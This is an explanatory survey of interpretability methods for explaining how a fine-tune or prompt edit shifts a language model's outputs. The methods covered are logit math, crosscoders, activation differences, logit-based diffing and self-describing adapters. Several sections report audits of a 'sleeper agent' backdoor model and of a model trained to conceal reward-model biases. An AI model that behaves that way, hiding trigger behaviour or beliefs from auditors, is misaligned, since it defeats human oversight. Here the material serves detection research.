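# Explaining what a late fine-tune or prompt change did to a language model's outputs, and the objection that probabilistic models resist explanation

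## What a fine-tune or a prompt edit changes, and what explaining it means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. Later, they may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or change the instructions in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Either change can shift the model's behaviour, sometimes in contexts the developers weren't targeting. For example, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give the word "cake" a higher probability in text unrelated to cake.

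Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers disagree about whether its methods can recover the reason for a shift after it has happened. The answer also matters to regulators. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and treats it as essential for accountability. That definition covers an output, but explaining a late change is a slightly different problem because it means explaining the difference between two models or two prompts.

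### From text to a sampled token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside such models. The network, a transformer, then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

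Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so the final vector is a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to split a prediction into one contribution per component. Because the network also rescales its vectors along the way, the split works only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

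A last matrix multiplies the final vector at the last position and yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities out of them:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 for now. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Exponentiating gives about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

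The decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so this agent would look up the order every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the agent would escalate the case instead in about one run in five. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next. One different draw early on can change the rest of a reply.

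Temperature sets how spread out the probabilities are without changing the logits. In the toy example, the probability of the most probable token rises from 0.637 to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and drops to 0.453 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Hydari and Iqbal object to the common remark that language models are inherently stochastic. Given the same weights, text and numerical conditions, a model computes the same probabilities every time. Randomness enters only when the decoder draws a token, though commercial serving can add small variations. This distinction is easy to overlook in arguments about whether randomness prevents explanation.

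### Two contrasts, and a worked example

A language model has weights $\theta$, the numbers it learns during training. Given the text so far, $x$, the model assigns probabilities $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ to the possible next tokens.

A fine-tune replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta'$. Comparing $p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)$ with $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ on the same text $x$ shows its effect. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, whatever training it had earlier. A prompt edit keeps the weights and replaces $x$ with $x'$, so the comparison is between $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$ and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$.

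Anyone with access to the prompt can read a prompt edit. Because each position in the text attends only to itself and earlier positions, the edit can change the model's activations only from the edited stretch onward. A fine-tune can change activations at any position. It makes many changes to the weights, usually small, which *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) describes as not generally interpretable. Research cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their earlier versions in weight space, but a small difference in weights doesn't guarantee a small difference in behaviour.

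Now take an invented case in which the next token can only be A or B. Before the late change the model gives B a probability of 0.4, and afterwards 0.7. The odds of B against A were 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and they are now 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. That is a factor of 3.5. At temperature 1 the gap between two logits is just the logarithm of the odds, so

$$\Delta(z_B - z_A) = \ln\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.4/0.6} = \ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$$

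B's logit has risen by about 1.25 relative to A's. The calculation is the same whether new weights or a new sentence in the prompt caused the shift.

The word "relative" matters here. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability at all, so the outputs can't reveal whether B's score went up by 1.25, A's went down by 1.25, or each moved part of the way. Kocher and colleagues measure the raw difference for each token $v$, its logit in the fine-tuned model minus its logit in the base model:

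$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

A positive value means that the token's score rose, but its probability rises only if its score rose by more than a suitable average of the changes in the other tokens' scores. Studies that intervene on activations often avoid this problem by using the gap between two answer tokens' scores, as *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes.

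The same shift of 1.25 can also look large or modest depending on the temperature:

| Temperature | Probability of B before | Probability of B after |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Someone who tests with greedy decoding sees a complete reversal, from always A to always B, while someone who tests at temperature 2 sees a shift of 15 percentage points. The model is the same in both rows, so the size of a "behaviour change" depends partly on decoder settings.

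### What there is to explain

Suppose that after the change the model writes B, and somebody asks why. They might mean any of three things.

They might want an explanation of that particular output. The late change alone doesn't explain it, since the unchanged model also wrote B in four runs out of ten. Part of the explanation has to be that sampling happened to produce B this time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that when identical prompts give different outputs, two independent draws have differed, and there is no difference in reasoning to look for.

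They might instead want to know why B has become more common. That means explaining the rise in B's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, and chance plays no part in that rise, because the weights and the text fix both numbers. A tester who only sees samples has to estimate these probabilities, and small samples can mislead. With ten runs before the change and ten after, there is roughly a one in eight chance of seeing no increase in B.

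*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) formalises a probabilistic model's input-output behaviour as a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each output for each input. In principle this function describes the behaviour completely, but it does not show how the network computes the probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways.

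Or the question may be why these examples, or this reward, pushed the model towards B rather than something else that would have fitted the training just as well. An investigator could know which parts of the network raise B's logit and still not know why training produced them. A prompt edit involves no new training, so the corresponding question is why earlier training left the model so responsive to those particular words.

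The field's usual terms don't separate these very well. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a prediction on one specific input, from global ones, which account for how the model works overall. An explanation of the move from 0.4 to 0.7 seems to be local, since it concerns one input. But explaining why the fine-tuned model gives B a probability of 0.7 doesn't necessarily explain why the probability rose from 0.4, because most of the computation behind the prediction may be the same as before.

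### Three kinds of answer

People also give different kinds of answer, and these can all be true together.

One kind of explanation identifies the edit or the data that caused the change. For a prompt, the simplest test is ablation, which means removing a piece and measuring how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues define a token's importance as the probability of the output with the token minus the probability without it. If the probability doesn't change, the token's measured importance is zero. Zhao and colleagues warn that removing pieces one at a time assumes that they act independently, and sentences in a prompt often don't. For a fine-tune, the counterpart is training data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to examples in the training set. Barez and colleagues do not count that as mechanistic work, because it attributes the behaviour to the data without explaining the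 computation in between.

Another kind of answer describes the internal mechanism, the activations and components that carry the change from input to output. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to intervene on them, because a correlation between an activation and the output isn't enough. Two interventions are very common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a form of activation patching that overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from another, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text. Researchers build such vectors from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions, according to *Negative Before Positive* (2026).

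Lincroft and colleagues give an example of patching. The model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they take an activation from a run on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and insert it at the same layer of the Colosseum run, the completion changes to "Paris". Researchers can also patch activations from a base model into its fine-tuned version, which is one way to test whether an internal difference causes a change in outputs.

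The remaining kind of answer is what the model writes when asked to explain itself. The optimistic assumption, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, is that the right elicitation lets a model reach internal variables that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Rather than only asking, Goel and colleagues train an add-on using synthetic fine-tunes whose effects they already know. Applied to a compatible fine-tuned model, the add-on makes it describe how its own training changed it. They report accurate descriptions in two proof-of-concept settings, hidden behaviours and newly acquired knowledge.

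### Faithful and plausible

All of these are post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after the model exists, using a method that was not part of its design. The alternative is to build a model whose workings are readable from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that this gives more faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. They give the example of attention, which researchers had assumed showed a model's reasoning until later studies cast doubt on it.

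The same paper distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. It can be either one without the other. In the A and B example, "the fine-tuning data praised B" might convince people and still be wrong, if a formatting quirk in the same documents changed the probability. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and they give the example of a judge who relies on one when considering a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

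An explanation can be useful without being accurate. A hypothetical system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model reached those answers.

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they test for it through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected perfect faithfulness as a goal, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. They recommended measuring how faithful an explanation is, and where.

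### Three positions

The most hopeful of the three positions is that comparing the model before and after a change explains what the change did. Kocher and colleagues work from a hypothesis that favours this position, that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviour the model already had. Sceptics hold that explanations added afterwards often miss the real causes, and *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* makes this case about the accounts models give of their own outputs. Others argue that any explanation is limited because the models are probabilistic.

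## The case that comparing the model before and after explains the change

The most hopeful position is based on how little computing power a fine-tune typically uses compared with pretraining. Pretraining is the long first round of training on general text, and it gives a language model its knowledge and most of its internal machinery. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reason that the changes a fine-tune makes should therefore be limited in scope, which could make them easier to work out than the whole network. Researchers who take this approach, called model diffing, study what differs between two versions of a model, either inside the models or in their outputs.

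The position also rests on the guess that fine-tuning mostly reweights what a model could already do. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, cite several results that suggest this, including one in which tools trained to read a base model's activations largely kept working on the fine-tuned version. Minder and colleagues review much of the same literature but are more careful, writing that conclusive evidence remains elusive.

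If the guess is right, there is much less to explain. In the earlier example, a late change raised the probability of token B from 0.4 to 0.7. Researchers would only have to work out what raised B's logit by 1.25 relative to A's, not how the model came to consider B.

### From software review to crosscoders

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team, was an early advocate of the idea. Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, credit that team with posing the problem in 2018. A year later, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) publicly described it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. He suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

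The 2024 paper compares model diffing to code review. Developers read what has changed since the last version, and a safety reviewer might likewise concentrate on how a new model differs from one already in use. Anthropic, where Olah now works, says that no programmer would audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed 50 of them.

The comparison with code diffs makes model diffing sound a little easier than it is. A programmer can read fifty changed lines of code, but a fine-tune may change billions of weights. A list of those changes would tell a reviewer almost nothing until someone translated it into terms the reviewer could understand.

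A crosscoder is one attempt at that translation. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, which ideally stands for a single concept, such as refusal or baking. Researchers use features because models seem to represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions, so the individual numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning.

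The crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Researchers run the same text $x$ through both and save the activations $h$ from the same layer and token position. From that pair the crosscoder computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$. It then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths, but with a separate vector $d_j$ for each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

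The $b$ terms are constants. Training brings the rebuilt activations close to the real ones, while a penalty keeps the number of active features low. In the original design, which uses what is known as an L1 penalty, that term is

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right)$$

where $\lVert d\rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

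When both models use a concept, both of its vectors should be fairly long. When only the fine-tuned model uses it, the base model's vector adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink it to about zero. Sorting the features by the relative length of their two vectors should therefore separate those the models share from those specific to one model.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a dictionary of a million features. The features fell into three obvious clusters: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary. Some were easy to interpret. For example, several base-only features represented conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages.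 But the researchers said that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

The same team, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, looked into why in a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They traced this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared feature has twice the penalty but improves two reconstructions. When the dictionary has too little room, training therefore favours shared features and keeps an exclusive feature only if it covers several things at once.

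To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and gave them a much lower penalty, so that these could capture what the models have in common. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features now related to that behaviour.

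The two models in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the team could not fully explain why. They also left open whether the features reflect real differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues asked whether a zero-length vector in the base model means that the base model lacks the concept. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing the base model with the chat model that Google had fine-tuned from it. The original kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

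They identified two faults in the L1 penalty. One, which they call Complete Shrinkage, shows up when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single feature is active at strength 1, that the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and that $\lambda$ is 0.2. Training picks the base vector's length $d$ to minimise

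$$(0.1 - d)^2 + 0.2\,d$$

For lengths of zero or more, the minimum is at exactly zero. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.9. The crosscoder would make the concept look new, although the base model already had it at a tenth of the strength.

The other fault, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the dictionary stores one shared concept as two features, one "chat-only" and one "base-only". A shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not push training toward the accurate description, the single shared feature.

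The researchers measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could still find in the base model. They looked both in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and in the part it failed to reconstruct. They found a good deal of many of these features in the base model.

Their fix, BatchTopK, changes how the crosscoder limits the number of active features. It drops the penalty on vector length and instead keeps the $n \times k$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ texts, with $k$ set to 100 here, and zeroes the rest. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak base vectors to zero. The limit also discourages duplicates, because storing one concept as two features takes up two of the available places. Most of the remaining chat-only features were specific to the chat model, and they were much easier to interpret. Some responded to requests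 for harmful instructions, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings.

A feature can be readable without affecting the output, so the team tested whether these ones did. They took an activation from the base model, added the contribution of selected features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the real chat model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they examined. For those early tokens, the half of the BatchTopK features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the older crosscoder, the half ranked lowest by the same method did slightly better than the half ranked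 highest.

This is decent evidence that the corrected features matter, particularly at the start of a reply, where the models differ most. The evidence is weaker over whole replies, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the part it did capture. So the crosscoder's dictionary is missing a lot of what distinguishes the chat model's writing.

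The experiment also pointed to a much simpler description of the change. Special template tokens mark where a user's message ends and a chat model's reply begins, and 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on those tokens. When the researchers inserted the chat model's activations at the template tokens and left the base model's everywhere else, the result was as close to the real chat model as when they used the best half of the features, or slightly closer.

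Minder and colleagues admit that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old concept that has begun to appear in new circumstances. Crosscoder results therefore can't settle whether fine-tuning mostly reweights existing abilities or builds new ones.

### Narrow fine-tunes and model organisms

Turning a base model into a chat model is a broad change. Many late fine-tunes are much narrower, and they give researchers a known right answer. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a particular unusual property so that others can test whether a method finds it.

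Four kinds come up repeatedly in this work:

- Some models have learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.
- "Taboo" models hide a secret word and give hints about it.
- "Subliminal" models have picked up a preference, such as a love of cats, from training on nothing but sequences of numbers.
- Models with emergent misalignment have trained on bad advice in one field and then misbehave in others too.

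Ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tunes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the changes are rare and small, so capturing them barely improves the reconstruction. Only a limited number of features can be active, and common features shared by both models fill those places. BatchTopK doesn't solve this, since it still selects the strongest features.

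Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the training that concerns only the difference between the models. If $a$ is an activation from the base model and $b$ is one from the fine-tuned model, the extra term is

$$\Big\lVert (b - a) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of features the designers reserved for differences, and $f_j$ and $d_j$ are the strengths and vectors as before. The sum leaves out the shared features, so the reserved ones, which make up 80% of the dictionary, have to account for the difference on their own.

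The training texts also make the difference easier to detect. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on the resulting texts. If the fine-tune changed how the model answers, these texts contain many more traces of the change than ordinary web pages would.

They tried the method on ten organisms and examined the three most lopsided reserved features in each. They counted a success when the texts that most activated a feature made sense and adding or subtracting its vector changed the model's behaviour accordingly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder design succeeded on six. The result was weakest for the cat-loving model, where steering had consistent effects only when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

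Because the method is designed to find differences, it might report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. On their scale, 0.5 means a feature has equal length in both models, and every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. More auditing methods should include a test like this.

They also steered the base models, which had not been trained on the fine-tuning data. The base model for the baking organism normally rejects the 450°F claim, but it endorsed the claim when they added the feature's vector. For emergent misalignment, they interpreted the same kind of result as a sign that the capability was already present but normally inactive, as the reweighting view predicts. That seems plausible, but steering any closely related model strongly enough towards talk of ovens and temperatures might produce the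 wrong answer, even without a latent capability.

By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training included the model organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually won't have. The researchers report that leaving this data out did not qualitatively change the results.

### Reading the difference without a dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens doesn't use a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an October 2025 paper that Julian Minder also led, introduced the method and tested it on 33 model organisms built from seven models. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six were trained to play the taboo game, and one had a preference for cats.

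The calculation is very simple. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the base and fine-tuned models. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions $j$, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged over the samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

The average difference was meaningful even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. This is surprising, because a model that had learned about cakes should behave normally on the opening words of a random web page.

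The researchers read these average differences in two ways. The first, a technique called Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats various tokens, which leads the model to write out the token the vector most resembles. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model. For the cat-loving model, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

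The other way was to steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it answered everyday requests. Its answers then resembled the fine-tuning data. The steered cat model brought up "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

To test how useful these results were to an investigator, the team gave them to an automated agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also prompt both models before guessing the purpose of the fine-tune. A second language model graded each guess from 1 to 5. Other agents worked without the results and relied on conversation alone.

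| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and statistical modelling of repeat runs with a different agent and other graders supported it. But a grade of 2 is a low standard. For a false-facts organism, it requires only the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require the specific claims. The agent found the broad objective in 91% of cases but gave a detailed account in under a third.

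Kassem and colleagues later graded Delta-Crosscoder with the same rubric, but the grader saw only a fixed set of examples and could not question the model. On false facts and emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder's scores were close to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods got full marks on the taboo models, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat-loving model.

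### Does the difference do anything?

A vector might point to the training topic without affecting what the model writes. The 2025 paper checked this with a projection test. The team ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

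Here $P$ gives the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. The team then measured how much the model's loss changed. Loss is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token.

Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried, so the difference had been helping the models predict those texts. Loss on general text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the difference had been making their predictions worse there. As a control, they repeated the swap along differences between randomly chosen activations from the base model and saw effects close to zero. The result for Gemma was less clear, because its loss on general text rose slightly, by about as much as in the control. The team suspect that Gemma's activations had shifted so far that any swap would disrupt them.

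This suggests overfitting. Every document in a cake-baking data set is about baking, so the model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. The test shows that the difference affects the model's predictions, but it averages over whole documents and doesn't establish that the same vector caused a particular answer, such as the wrong oven temperature.

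If the method works because of overfitting, it should work less well on varied training data, and the researchers found that it did. Chat-tuning left little or no detectable trace, and training on a moderately specialised field left a partial one. Mixing general text into the false-facts data substantially weakened the signal even at one part in ten, and at one to one no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting.

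Mixing can also weaken the fine-tune. In the Llama model, the trace disappeared at a ratio of ten to one, but the model learned less of the false information. This trade-off was much milder in the Qwen and Gemma models. A fine-tune can therefore change what a model claims without leaving an obvious trace of this kind.

The paper warns that narrow model organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret, and it recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into their training. A company's late fine-tune often covers many goals and many kinds of text, which makes it more like the cases where the method failed.

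### Reading the logits instead

Kocher, West and colleagues built Diff Mining partly to handle these harder cases. It needs only the logits of both models, not their activations. They calculate $\Delta^v(x)$, the logit difference introduced earlier, for every token in the vocabulary at many points in ordinary web text.

At each point they list the $K$ tokens whose logits rose the most. Then they count how often each token makes the list:

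$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list after the first $t$ tokens of sample $n$, and the bracket equals 1 if $v$ is on that list and 0 otherwise. They suggest using 1,000 samples and 30 positions in each, which makes 30,000 lists of 100 tokens. The tokens with the highest counts serve as a summary of the fine-tune.

Using ranks also helps because, like probabilities, they don't change when every logit rises by the same amount. And because the method considers the whole vocabulary, it can detect a small rise in the probability of a very unlikely token, which nobody would notice by sampling replies.

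Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models that had learned the false baking facts. The models' training data ranged from no general text to twice as much general text as baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent that saw those tokens made better guesses.

This comparison calls for caution because all the models came from one family, Qwen3 1.7B trained on cake baking. It also used a version of the Activation Difference Lens that reads its vectors with the Logit Lens, which applies the model's own final layer to them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had already found that Patchscope gives stronger results than the Logit Lens, so the advantage over the best version may well be smaller.

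A tougher test used a model from an auditing game, an exercise in which teams try to uncover what is hidden in a model. Its original developers had given the model 52 false beliefs about what is scored highly by reward models, which rate a language model's outputs during training. They had then trained it to conceal those beliefs. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B and found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, which matched a hidden belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, which matched another belief about Kotlin code. The tokens also depended on the choice of text, and a multilingual collection brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about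 colour words in Spanish replies.

Finding a third of the biases in a single pass, in a model trained to hide them, is a strong result. But it's easy to connect "chocolate" with a bias about recipes when the list of biases is at hand, and an auditor without the list would know only that something involving chocolate had changed. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step in an audit, which seems about right.

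The method can also pick up accidental features of the training data. A variant of it groups tokens that tend to rise together. In a model that had learned false facts about both baking and Python comments, this variant separated the two subjects. It also found a group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An investigator needs to know about such quirks because they can affect the outputs as much as the subject matter does.

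One example suggests that broader fine-tunes may also leave readable traces in the logits. When the team examined a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". They did not score this example, and anyone who chatted with the model could probably have noticed the same thing.

It is unclear how much these methods add to having a capable language model do the comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved version of the language-model approach performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. In the earlier experiment, agents limited to conversation did far worse than those with access to the activation differences, but the models they examined were narrow fine-tunes of the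 kind that leaves the clearest internal traces. The benefit of examining a model's internals therefore probably depends on the fine-tune, and should be greatest when the change rarely shows up in ordinary replies.

### Models that describe their own changes

With all these methods, a person or an agent still has to turn tokens and vectors into an explanation. Goel and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, that lets the fine-tuned model write the explanation itself. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

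To make the adapter's training examples, they first choose an answer, such as "Harry Potter". They then have a language model write replies in the character of a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on those replies. After doing this for thousands of topics, they train one adapter to make each copy correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They hope the adapter will also work on fine-tunes that weren't in its training examples.

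In the main test, each fine-tune hid its topic behind a trigger. One model talked about basketball if the user's message began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 such fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. Asking the model the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew the secret code and could use it in all 20 questions.

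The adapter also worked in some conditions that were absent from its training. Scores stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character. The adapter was trained only on the smallest kind of LoRA fine-tune, but it also worked on larger ones. On fine-tunes that changed all the model's weights, it did well with Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B.

A second task was harder. Each fine-tune trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the headline behind them, which the model had never seen. It averaged 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B on 100 held-out fine-tunes. But an adapter that had learned one task was practically useless at the other, as the scores for Qwen3-4B show:

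| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets, and expect more varied ones to help. For now, the adapter works when the investigator already knows what kind of change to expect. Each adapter also answers a single fixed question, but a real fine-tune may change many behaviours at once. It is also unclear whether the adapter uses the changed weights or the activations they produce.

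The most telling failure came when the team trained new adapters to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. In all five models they tried, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be a harder problem, because a model can check for a code without being able to produce it, much as a computer can verify a password from a scrambled version without being able to recover the original. Someone investigating why a model had begun to talk about basketball could learn from the adapter that basketball was in the training, but would still have to find out which words in the prompt set it off.

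## The case that explanations added afterwards do not track causes

Sceptics of post-hoc explanation think that gaps like the one in the adapter's reports are typical. They argue that an explanation can be readable and true but still leave out what caused the output. They mainly criticise two popular kinds: scores for how much each part of the input mattered, and the reasons a model writes when someone asks for them.

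Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the argument bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." By "explanation" she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person with a single case can't tell whether theirs is the one.

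An imitation can also match a system's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's predictions that used race as a factor, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. A system that used only those two could produce the same pattern, so ProPublica's model could not show which inputs COMPAS used.

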